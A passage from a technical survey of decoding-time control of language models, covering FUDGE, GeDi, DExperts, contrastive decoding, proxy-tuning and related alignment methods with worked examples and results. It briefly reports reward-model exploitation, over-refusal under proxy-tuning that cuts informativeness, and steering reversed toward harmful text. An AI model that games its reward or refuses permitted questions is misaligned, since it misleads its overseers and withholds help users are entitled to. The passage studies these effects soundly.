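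Ghazvininejad and colleagues also used the star ratings to choose new default weights. Users preferred the new defaults in 59% of comparisons, but only 29 people took part, so the difference could be due to chance. Researchers were therefore already using human ratings to guide weighted decoding in 2017, though only to set seven weights. A year later, Holtzman and colleagues replaced word features with trained classifiers in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*.

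*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tested weighted decoding in a small-talk chatbot, with more than 100 people rating each version. One feature favored rare words, to make the replies less generic. When someone mentioned studying law, the uncontrolled chatbot replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With this feature at a weight of 3, it also asked how long the person had been studying. At a weight of 7, it wrote "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 4.

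| Weight on rare words | Fluency | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 3.34 | 2.43 |
| 0 | 3.66 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 3.65 | 2.99 |
| 6 | 3.52 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 2.40 |

A moderate weight barely reduced fluency, but fluency collapsed at weights between 6 and 8, and the weight at which replies became nonsense varied by example. The effect also depended on the feature. Penalizing repetition raised fluency from 3.23 to 3.66, while favoring words related to the other person's last message lowered it at every positive weight tested.

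Scoring words in isolation also caused problems when See and colleagues tried to control how often the chatbot asked questions by weighting a list of question words. A negative weight discouraged harmless sentences such as "I'm learning how to knit", which contains "how", and a positive one could produce "Who? When? How?". Training the chatbot on labeled replies, an approach similar to control codes, worked far better because the label described the whole reply. See and colleagues concluded that learned control was safer than altering the probabilities afterwards.

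### Bayes' rule for one token

Bayes' rule gives a more principled score. For attribute a, the probability of the next token is

P(next | prefix, a) = P(a | prefix, next) · P(next | prefix) / P(a | prefix).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it drops out:

P(next | prefix, a) ∝ P(a | prefix, next) · P(next | prefix)

The base model supplies the last term. The other term is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if this token comes next. Suppose we want positive sentiment, the text so far is "The waiter was", and there are only three candidate tokens.

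| Next word | Base model | Chance of a positive sentence | Product | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 12% |
| never | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 44% |
| kind | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 44% |

The products add up to 0.41, the chance that the sentence would have turned out positive without control. Dividing each product by 0.41 gives the last column. "Never" ends up as likely as "kind" because the sentence may well continue with "rude" or "late". Scoring with a list of positive words would give "never" no credit.

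Applying this rule at every step gives the same result as applying Bayes' rule to the whole text. Each step multiplies the base model's probability by P(a | prefix, next) / P(a | prefix). The numerator at one step is the denominator at the next, so everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator. This leaves p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a), which equals p(x|a). With a perfect estimate of P(a | prefix, next), a program could draw exact samples from p(x|a) without discarding any drafts.

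### A classifier for unfinished texts

Yang and Klein's FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) uses a classifier trained on unfinished texts to estimate the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute. A formal sentence of 20 tokens provides 20 training examples, from the first token alone to the whole sentence, all labeled "formal". The first word seldom reveals much, so the classifier learns to give it a probability close to the average. Its estimates become more definite as the text grows.

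PPLM scores the text as it would stand one token later, while FUDGE's classifier predicts how the text will end. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE wrote "pretty clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. Writing "clear" immediately would have put it on the eighth.

For each new token, FUDGE takes the base model's 200 most likely candidates and runs the classifier on the text with each one appended. It adds the log of the classifier's probability to the base model's log-probability, converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1, and samples a token. Yang and Klein used small recurrent networks as classifiers, so scoring 200 candidates took little compute.

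FUDGE combines attributes as PPLM does, by adding the log-probabilities from several classifiers. For topic control, each topic was a list of N words, and a classifier estimated how likely each word was to appear later in the text. Adding all N log-probabilities would have required the text to include every word on the list, so Yang and Klein multiplied the sum by 4/N, assuming that about four of the words are enough to put a text on topic.

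FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities, so a user can switch to a larger model without retraining the classifier if both models split text into tokens the same way. FUDGE can't guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute, because the classifier makes mistakes and FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens the base model rates most likely.

A decoding method can guarantee simpler properties, such as the presence of chosen keywords. In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 include keywords without training a classifier. They raised each word's score according to how close its meaning was to a keyword, and strengthened this effect as the text approached its maximum length. When there was only enough room left for the missing keywords, the method forced GPT-2 to output them. The guarantee is possible because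 a program can check for a keyword at any moment, whereas formality and harmlessness depend on the whole text and have to be predicted.

### Couplets, topics and translations

FUDGE had a 44% success rate on Shakespeare's couplets, compared with 21% for fine-tuning, even though its training texts contained essentially no correct couplets. Yang and Klein drew ten million samples from GPT-2 and trained separate classifiers for meter, rhyme and sentence endings. Few samples met all three requirements, but each classifier only had to learn one. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check 45% of the time, because it rejected loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations. FUDGE's lines scored lower for grammar than uncontrolled GPT-2's (0.44 versus 0.52), but no lower than the fine-tuned model's.

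For topics, human judges compared FUDGE with each rival in turn and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Rival | On topic: rival | On topic: FUDGE | Fluency: rival | Fluency: FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 16% | 78% | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24% | 76% | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Fixed bonus for listed words | 49% | 75% | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| PPLM | 45% | 74% | 4.05 | 4.16 |

The third row shows early weighted decoding, and its results match See and colleagues' finding. Half of its texts were on topic, but they often ended up repeating the listed words. FUDGE also adjusts only the output probabilities, so the early method's poor fluency came from its crude score, not from weighted decoding itself. FUDGE finished all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

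The translation results were more modest. The task was to turn transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. The reference texts for BLEU were fluent human translations, and a separate classifier estimated formality.

| Method | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| With FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| With a style-transfer model applied afterwards | 7.87 | 0.96 |

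FUDGE often did little more than correct punctuation or capitalization, although it also turned "Ah, in my, in England" into "Ah, in England". The style-transfer model made nearly everything formal but lost much of the meaning. FUDGE kept the meaning because it still used the translation model's probabilities to choose each token, but it made the text only slightly more formal.

### The same target as reinforcement learning

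In theory, preference training of the kind Ziegler and colleagues used can have exactly the same target as FUDGE, and a short derivation shows why. Let p be the base model and q the model after training. Training tries to maximize

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q ‖ p),

the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Now define a distribution

π(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x) and substituting the result into J gives

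J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best q is therefore π, which is p(x|a) when the reward is log p(a|x) and β is 1.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) worked through this case, using the probability that a text is inoffensive as p(a|x). They argued that the method works because of the KL penalty. Without it, the best model generates only the text with the highest reward, a failure they call distribution collapse.

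Suppose, for example, that there are only two texts, A and B. The base model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the probability of having the attribute is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

| Model after training | Average reward | Reward minus penalty (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: 80% A, 20% B | −1.86 | −1.86 |
| Always B | −0.11 | −1.71 |
| Bayes' rule: 31% A, 69% B | −0.78 | −1.35 |

Judged on reward alone, always writing B is best. With the penalty, the mixture given by Bayes' rule comes out ahead.

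The same mathematics gives FUDGE's classifier a place in reinforcement learning. To sample from π one token at a time, a program needs

π(next | prefix) ∝ p(next | prefix) · E[exp(r(x)/β) | prefix, next],

where the average is over all the ways the base model might finish the text. With the reward and β chosen as above, this average is P(a | prefix, next), which is what FUDGE's classifier estimates. The logarithm of the classifier's output is therefore a kind of value function, like the one RE-Control uses to predict the final reward.

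Korbak and colleagues saw a practical benefit in separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Fine-tuning approximates the target by changing the model's weights, while weighted decoding and PPLM approximate it as the text is generated. A bad result can come from a reward that misses what people want or from a poor approximation of the target. The equivalence holds only at the optimum and does not show which approximation is better. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a text on AI safety, took up the result but noted that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training early.

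### Rewards learned from human preferences

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turned this connection into a method for aligning chatbots. The method multiplies the base model's probability for each token by exp(λV), where λ is the control strength and the value function V is the expected reward if the base model finishes the text from there. The paper proved that training as FUDGE does, but with a reward in place of the label, leads to V if the training texts are samples from the base model. Yang and Klein trained their couplet and topic classifiers on such samples, but they trained their formality classifier on a separate collection of sentences.

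Mudgal and colleagues apply the KL penalty to each token separately, so their value function differs slightly from FUDGE's. Suppose half of the likely continuations have a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive and the other half a 0.1 chance. FUDGE averages the probabilities and gets 0.5. With log-probability as the reward, Mudgal and colleagues average the logarithms, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Their rule therefore gives a prefix a lower score than FUDGE does when some of its likely continuations would probably be offensive.

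They also proposed a second training method, which matches each prefix's value to the average value one token later, as in RE-Control. This method doesn't require new samples from the base model. For conversations, the reward was the log-probability given to a response by a classifier trained on human comparisons of two responses. This reward still has the form log p(*a*|*x*), where *a* means "helpful and harmless".

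Reweighting single tokens improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little. A blockwise version did much better. It samples several continuations of, for example, 32 tokens, keeps the one that the value function scores highest, and repeats. If each block were as long as the whole response, this would be ordinary reranking. In the main test of helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise control did worse than reranking, but it matched reranking when the same value function guided a different base model. On the simpler task of making replies longer, it did about as well with 6 candidates per block as reranking did with 50 complete replies.

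Noisy value estimates are probably one reason for the weak results with single tokens. When choosing the better of two finished responses, the reward model matched human preferences 71% of the time, while the value functions did so only about 63% of the time. Predicting preferences from an unfinished response is presumably harder. Mudgal and colleagues also found that alignment methods improved safety inconsistently, and urged extreme caution in using them for that purpose.

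*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model instead of a value function. It appends each of the ten most likely tokens to the text in turn, scores the result with the reward model, and adds w times that score to the language model's score for that token. The reward model was trained only on complete responses, but ARGS uses it to score partial ones. FUDGE avoided this mismatch by training on every prefix.

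Even so, the average reward rose by 19.56% over always taking the likeliest token. The reward model that guided the text also measured the improvement, so this figure probably overstates it. GPT-4 rated the guided responses as better or equally good in 64.33% of comparisons. When Khanov and colleagues raised w further, the text became less coherent, and eventually the reward fell too. They suspected that a high weight favors short-term reward, as one would expect from a model that scores fragments as if they were finished.

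*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) kept FUDGE's training on prefixes and focused on reducing computation. A reward model that reprocesses the whole text for each of 50 candidates at each step must process about 250,000 tokens for a 100-token passage. Deng and Raffel's reward model works from left to right and stores its earlier activations, so it processes only each new candidate, 5,000 tokens in all. With a small GPT-2 as the reward model, the method took 3.4 times as much computation as running a larger GPT-2 alone, but only about 3% more than running the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA alone.

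Their reward model gives each candidate a score ρ between 0 and 1, learned from ratings of toxicity or sentiment. The method then multiplies the candidate's probability by exp(βρ), where β is now the control strength. This departs from Bayes' rule. For two candidates that score 0.9 and 0.1, Bayes' rule would favor the better one by a factor of 9, but at β = 1 this formula favors it by only 2.2. A larger β can raise that factor to 9, but the formula never favors the best candidate over the worst by more than exp(β). A token that is certain to ruin the text, which would have zero probability under Bayes' rule, can therefore still be chosen.

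### What was new after FUDGE

FUDGE already had most of the components of guidance during decoding, which Khanov and colleagues later presented as a new perspective for AI safety. It used a frozen base model, a small separate scorer, a shortlist of likely tokens, predictions about the finished text, and scores that users could add together. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge much of this by naming one of their variants CD-FUDGE.

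Preference rewards let the scorer measure properties that no one had defined. FUDGE's labels came from rules, word lists or an annotated dataset, so someone had to define the property first. People can say which of two answers is more helpful without defining helpfulness, but a scorer trained on their preferences is less reliable. A rule can check whether a line rhymes, whereas annotators often disagree about which answer is better, and a reward model only approximates their choices. Korbak and colleagues warn that a language model can exploit errors in the reward model it is optimized against.

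Researchers also changed how they chose the control strength. For an attribute with a clear definition, Bayes' rule sets the strength at 1, and Yang and Klein left it there. A preference score has no such setting, so later researchers tried a range of strengths and compared the reward with the distance from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues also combined rewards during decoding. Their helpfulness reward made replies longer, so they subtracted a length reward, which corrected the length without retraining but made the replies somewhat less helpful.

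More recent work pursues the same target by other methods. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* cites both ARGS and reward-augmented decoding, but its method revises complete responses. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the equivalence with Bayesian inference to black-box agents, which act over many steps and whose weights the user can't access. It replaces the text x in the formula with the agent's whole sequence of states, and the proof is otherwise the same.

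## GeDi and DExperts, which compare two language models

FUDGE runs its classifier once per candidate token, which is practical only with a small classifier and a shortlist of candidates. Covering GPT-2's whole vocabulary would take 50,257 runs for each new token. Some months earlier, Krause and colleagues had avoided these repeated runs with GeDi, short for "generative discriminator". They used a second language model as the classifier, because a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary in a single pass.

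### A classifier that needs two passes

GeDi's guide is a small class-conditional language model, trained with labels in front of the text as CTRL was. For each new token, GeDi runs the guide twice on the text so far, once under the code for the wanted attribute, c, and once under the code for its opposite, c̄. The first pass shows how likely each token is in, for example, a positive review, and the second how likely it is in a negative one. Bayes' rule turns each pair of probabilities into a classification. If both classes are equally common and we consider a single step, the chance that a token belongs to a positive text is

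P(c|next) = p(next|c) / (p(next|c) + p(next|c̄)).

GeDi raises this chance to a power ω, the control strength, and multiplies it by the base model's probability:

p_new(next) ∝ p(next|prefix) · P(c|prefix, next)^ω

Suppose the guide has learned from film reviews, ω is 2, and there are only three candidate words.

| Next word | Base model | Guide, positive code | Guide, negative code | Chance of positive | Product | After control |
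|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.0640 | 80% |
| terrible | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.0040 | 5% |
| cinematic | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 16% |

"Cinematic" is the guide's most likely word under both codes, because film reviews use it often. Sampling directly from the guide under the positive code would produce it 67% of the time. In GeDi the two high probabilities cancel, and the word is slightly less likely than under the base model, where its probability is 20%. GeDi therefore uses what the guide learned about sentiment without its tendency to produce text about films.

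### Length, filtering and training

Over a longer text, the guide's evidence accumulates. If every token is 1.1 times as likely under the positive code, then after 100 tokens the text as a whole is about 13,800 times as likely, the classifier is almost certain, and the next word makes no difference. Krause and colleagues therefore scaled the evidence by the length of the text, t:

P(c|x₁…xₜ) = P(c) · p(x₁…xₜ|c)^(k/t) / Σ P(c′) · p(x₁…xₜ|c′)^(k/t)

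The sum runs over the two codes, P(c) is the prior probability of a code, and k is a scale learned in training. With k = 1, the 100-token text has a 52% probability of being positive, instead of one near 100%.

Without this scaling, GeDi would estimate the same kind of quantity as FUDGE. The guide's p(x₁…xₜ|c) is the probability that a positive text begins with these words, so Bayes' rule gives the chance that a text with this beginning will turn out to be positive. With the scaling, the result no longer has that exact meaning, but the classifier stays responsive. The scaling also reduces the effect of each word, which helps explain why the recommended ω for GeDi is as high as 30. For example, if the earlier words of a text are evenly balanced and k = 1 again, a twentieth token that is four times as likely under the positive code raises the chance of a positive text only from 50% to 51.7%.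 Raising these probabilities to the thirtieth power increases the word's probability relative to a neutral word's by a factor of 2.8.

GeDi then filters the candidate tokens. It ranks them by their chance of belonging to the wanted class and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they hold at least a share ρ of the reweighted probability. It also keeps any other token whose chance is above a threshold τ, and discards the rest. The usual settings are ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8. In the three-word example, "wonderful" alone holds 80% of the probability, so the filter would remove the other two words.

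Ordinary training on labeled text does not make the guide a good classifier. It rewards the guide for predicting a positive review well under the positive code, but doesn't penalize it for predicting the same review equally well under the negative code. Krause and colleagues added a second loss that does:

L = λ L_gen + (1 − λ) L_disc

L_gen is the usual language-modeling loss under the correct code, averaged over the tokens. L_disc is −log P(c|x), where x is the complete text and c is its correct label, so it is 0.69 if the guide assigns both classes equal probability and 0.22 if it gives the correct class a probability of 0.8. A smaller λ puts more weight on classification, which may make the guide worse at generating text, but the base model is the one used for generation.

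### Book passages and unseen topics

To test sentiment control, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on film reviews and used it to steer GPT-2 XL as it continued passages from books. Human raters scored how positive and how book-like the continuations were. GeDi changed the tone strongly, somewhat more than PPLM did, and the text still read like a book. The guide writing alone did not produce book-like text, as the "cinematic" example would suggest. CTRL had trouble controlling the tone because it had learned sentiment from Amazon reviews.

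GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, about 1.6 times as long as GPT-2 XL alone. At that rate, a 256-token text takes about 24 seconds, compared with 13 minutes for PPLM.

Topics have no natural opposite, so Krause and colleagues used the codes "true" and "false", followed by the name of a topic. Half of the training examples paired a news story with "true" and its real topic, and the other half paired a story with "false" and a wrong topic. The guide learned to judge whether a topic word fits a text. In the 2020 preprint it learned this from only four topics, yet users could steer towards a topic that had never been a label by entering a new word. This works because the guide started as a pretrained GPT-2, which already represented the meaning of many words. CTRL's users could make up new codes only as web addresses. The final version of the paper appeared in the *Findings of EMNLP* in November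 2021.

### DExperts drops the classifier

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, kept the comparison between two language models but did not convert it into a classification. They fine-tuned one small GPT-2 on text with the wanted attribute, the expert, and another on text with the opposite attribute, the anti-expert. If z is the base model's vector of logits, and z⁺ and z⁻ are those of the expert and anti-expert, the new probabilities are

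softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where α is the control strength. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the softmax removes such constants. The formula is therefore equivalent to

p_new(next) ∝ p(next) · (p⁺(next) / p⁻(next))^α.

With the same three words and α = 2, "wonderful" gets 97%, "cinematic" 3% and "terrible" 0.4%. "Cinematic" again gains nothing, because its ratio is 1. A negative α reverses the direction, so it can push a model towards harmful text, a risk Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

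With equal priors and no length scaling, both rules adjust the base probability at a single step using the same ratio, r = p(next|c) / p(next|c̄). Dividing the top and bottom of GeDi's formula by p(next|c̄) gives r/(1 + r) as the probability of the wanted class. GeDi therefore multiplies the base probability by (r/(1 + r))^ω, and DExperts multiplies it by r^α. The table compares each word with a neutral one, for which r = 1, with ω and α both set to 2.

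| Ratio r | GeDi, relative to a neutral word | DExperts, relative to a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 10,000 |

For unwanted words the two methods behave similarly, since r/(1 + r) is close to r when r is small. But for wanted words, GeDi's multiplier can never exceed 1, so a wanted word becomes more likely only because others become less likely, and its advantage over a neutral word can't exceed 2^ω, which is 4 here. DExperts has no such limit. At ω = 30 GeDi's limit is about a billion and hardly matters for a single word, but GeDi still has little effect once the text is clearly positive, because the chance of the wanted class is then near 1 for almost every next word. (Length scaling reduces this problem, because it keeps the estimate away from 1.) DExperts uses only the ratio for the next token,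 so it keeps steering however positive the text already is.

An unlimited multiplier could make a token likely even if the base model gives it almost no probability. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by first restricting the choice to the base model's most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of its probability. The experts can reorder these tokens but can't add others.

### The sentiment comparison

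Each sentiment expert was fine-tuned on fewer than 5,000 film reviews, which took a little over three minutes for the largest size. The base model was GPT-2 Large. Liu and colleagues took sentence openings from general web text and sorted them by the sentiment of GPT-2's continuations. Neutral openings led to positive continuations about half the time, and negative openings led to no positive ones in 25 attempts. The table shows how often each method produced positive text from these openings, according to a classifier.

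| Method | Neutral openings | Negative openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.8 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| DExperts without the expert | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

The positive expert alone did best on negative openings, but it tended to make every text about films, much as GeDi's guide had done with books. In the row "DExperts without the expert", the base model took the expert's place, so the formula only pushed away from negative text. That worked for toxicity, where the only goal is to avoid toxic text, but avoiding negative text doesn't necessarily produce positive text.

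Steering towards negative text was easier. GPT-2 continued 99% of positive openings positively, and DExperts cut this to 36% and GeDi to 40%. Human judges also found the two methods close at making text negative, though GeDi's continuations were much less fluent and less relevant to the opening. Liu and colleagues suspect that almost any positive opening can plausibly turn negative, while a negative one is hard to continue positively.

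Liu and colleagues measured sentiment with a classifier trained on the same collection of film reviews as DExperts' experts, while GeDi's guide was trained on a different one. This could have favored DExperts, but GeDi's results became slightly worse when they retrained its guide on the shared collection, and human ratings supported the overall ranking. Liu and colleagues concluded that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than using them to estimate a class. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because GeDi also has one guide with two codes, a mixed training loss, length scaling and its own filter, and no test changed only the formula.

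DExperts took 0.24 seconds to generate 20 tokens with medium-sized experts, compared with 0.28 for GeDi, 0.09 for GPT-2 alone and 25 for PPLM. It also worked on GPT-3, whose weights the researchers could not see, because OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens and they could apply the formula to those.

In a last experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the base model with BART to rewrite existing sentences. "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment", but a complaint that mentioned good food and rude staff became just "A very nice restaurant". The latent-code methods had also lost content in this way. The paper presented the experiment only as a first exploration.

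### Subtracting a weaker model

The expert and anti-expert don't have to differ in sentiment. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compared a large model with a small one from the same family, so the "attribute" was whatever the large model did better. Small models repeat themselves and lose the thread more often. Each token's score is

log p_large(next) − log p_small(next),

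and a search looks for the continuation with the highest total. Nobody has to label or train anything.

This formula has no separate base model to keep the text sensible, so an unlimited ratio can favor absurd tokens. In one example, "NetMessage" made no sense in context but had the highest ratio of any token, with a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in a hundred trillion under the small one. The formula can also give low scores to correct tokens that are easy to predict. After "unic", both models gave the correct ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so it scored almost zero.

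Li and colleagues fixed both problems by allowing only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. This rule excludes "NetMessage". In "unicorn", no competitor can have a probability above 0.01, and the threshold is 0.099, so "orn" is the only candidate left and is chosen whatever its score. DExperts' restriction to the base model's likely tokens has a similar effect, but the new rule adapts more sharply to the model's confidence.

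The large models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and the small ones 100 to 125 million. On average across news, Wikipedia and stories, human judges preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, the standard method of drawing at random from the most likely tokens. Contrastive decoding produced somewhat less varied text. On stories, its diversity score with the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 0.83, compared with 0.94 for nucleus sampling. With the largest model, the scores were 0.89 and 0.93.

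### One model with and without its prompt

Li and colleagues also weakened the small model by hiding most of the prompt from it. If the same network plays both parts, only the difference in input remains, and their method becomes an objective that researchers had used for chatbots in 2016. Classifier-free guidance, which came to text from image generation, uses the same contrast to strengthen a prompt. If z_with and z_without are the logits with and without the prompt, the new logits are

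z_without + γ(z_with − z_without).

At γ = 1, this is the ordinary prompted model, and larger values strengthen the prompt's effect. If a word has a probability of 0.1 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, its weight before rescaling is 0.3 at γ = 1 and 0.52 at γ = 1.5.

Bayes' rule shows why the method is called classifier-free guidance. For a prompt c, the ratio p(next|prefix, c) / p(next|prefix) is proportional to P(c|prefix, next), the probability that the prompt was c given the text. Subtracting the log-probabilities without the prompt from those with it therefore provides the attribute model p(a|x) without training a separate classifier, and γ is the control strength s. GeDi derives its classifier in much the same way, but it compares the desired control code with an opposite code used in training, rather than comparing text with and without a prompt.

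Developers now apply this contrast to other kinds of input. *Temporal Contrastive Decoding* (2026) runs an audio-language model on a recording and on a blurred version of it, then uses the difference to correct the logits. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a safety method that measures how the logits change when a safety instruction is added to the prompt.

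### Borrowing another model's fine-tuning

The most direct route into alignment was to choose a pair of models that differ in their whole post-training. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, reached this idea from reinforcement learning. Under a KL penalty, the best fine-tuned model is π(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

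r(x) = β log(π(x)/p(x)) + a constant.

Any fine-tuned model can therefore be treated as if training had optimized it for a certain reward, and comparing it with its untuned version recovers that reward. Mitchell and colleagues took the difference from a small pair of models and added it to a large untuned one:

log p_large + (log p_small, tuned − log p_small, untuned)

This is DExperts with α = 1. In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favors places but can't identify the right one, while the large untuned model encodes the facts but may answer with a year. The sum favors the right city.

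The formula is exact if the large and small untuned models are the same. Otherwise it is an approximation, because Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities at each token instead of over whole responses. The small pair's preferences also reflect how small models tend to finish a text, and the large model may finish it differently.

The method let the researchers study what each stage of training contributes. Combining small-scale fine-tuning with a large pretrained model mainly improved factual accuracy, and captured nearly 70% of the gain from using the large fine-tuned model. Combining large-scale fine-tuning with a small pretrained model mainly improved helpfulness. GPT-4 judged both accuracy and helpfulness. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error, but when the researchers checked 30 disagreements, they sided with GPT-4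 in 77% of them.

They also made safety adjustable by training one small model only to be helpful and another only to be harmless, then mixing the two differences in any proportion during generation. Someone who asks how to steal a neighbor's guitars, for example, gets a different answer depending on the proportion. Adding the differences to a 70-billion-parameter base model instead of a 7-billion one gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness, with no further training. DExperts' formula already allowed several experts, but Liu and colleagues had not tried combining them.

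In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) explicitly took the same equation from DExperts and applied it to standard tests. Their proxies were Llama-2 7B and its chat version. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B with proxy-tuning | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
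| Arithmetic word problems | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Misleading questions, written answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Across all five tests, including one on toxicity, proxy-tuning closed a reported average of 88% of the gap between the untuned model and the real chat model. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model on its own closes about 76%, so most of the improvement comes from having any chat model. On arithmetic, proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

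The written answers in the last row count as successes if they are both true and informative. Proxy-tuning beat the real chat model there because its answers were true more often (92.3% against 85.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights may damage knowledge that proxy-tuning leaves intact. Some of the truthfulness may come from caution, however. When they varied α with a 13-billion-parameter base, higher values kept raising truthfulness, but informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then fell, probably because the model declined to answer more often. The words that proxy-tuning promoted most belonged to phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide".

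A larger base model did not always help. On a test of writing Python functions, the small code model scored 68.9% alone, 65.7% when it guided a 13-billion-parameter model, and 70.7% when it guided a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger models' broader general knowledge seems to add little once a small model has specialized.

DExperts already used the same equation and small guide models, and it could steer a model available only through its output. The new element was where the pair of guide models came from. Training a pair for an attribute such as sentiment requires two labeled collections of text, but a developer who releases both a base model and a chat version has already produced a pair. The difference between those two models covers helpfulness, refusals, format and tone together.

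Running three models also takes more computation than running one, but the increase is smaller when two of them are small. Mitchell and colleagues had the small chat model draft several tokens at a time and the other models check those tokens all at once. Drafting eight tokens at a time raised the speed from about 6 tokens per second to between 14 and 15 without changing the text.

### Alignment uses in 2025 and 2026

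Proxy-tuning adds and subtracts logits token by token, so all three models must share a vocabulary. This ruled out most combinations of models from different developers. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the restriction by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, a unit smaller than a token and common to all text. The paper applies the difference between a tuned and an untuned 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from another developer. The combination consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

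Some recent methods add a second model's scores without subtracting a third's. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a small reward model that produces a log-probability for each next token, multiplies it by a weight λ and adds it to the large model's log-probability. Like GeDi, it has the advantage over FUDGE of scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass. But nothing cancels the reward model's general tendencies, as GeDi's second code did for "cinematic", so its training has to ensure that the scores reflect preferences and not just which words are common.

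*ThinkBrake* (2025) applies the idea to a single token, the marker that ends a reasoning model's thinking. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and often go on for longer than they need to. ThinkBrake gives the end marker a bonus, and the justification is the same KL-penalized objective used in emulated fine-tuning. The method is presented in the paper as part of a line of work that runs from DExperts through proxy-tuning.

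*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) uses a small safety-trained model to protect larger models that have little safety training or have lost some of it through specialization. The same 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model guides five others, including models for mathematics, medicine and finance. Four of the five have a different vocabulary from the Qwen model. The method mixes the two models' predictions only at the beginning of a response. It starts three versions from the three most likely first tokens and extends each with the mixture. The larger model then finishes each version alone. Finally, the method picks the version with the best score.

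For most of the models, the mixture covers only the first six tokens, so nearly all of the response takes no more computation than usual to generate. This relies on the larger model continuing in the direction those tokens set. With six mixed tokens, the mathematics model sometimes began with a refusal and then complied anyway, so the researchers extended its mixture to 20 tokens to suppress this.

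## Steering vectors extracted from a frozen language model

GeDi and DExperts steer one language model with the help of others. Other researchers used only the frozen model and studied how much they could control its output by adding a single vector. This work began with *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, in which Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether every sentence has a vector that makes a language model write exactly that sentence.

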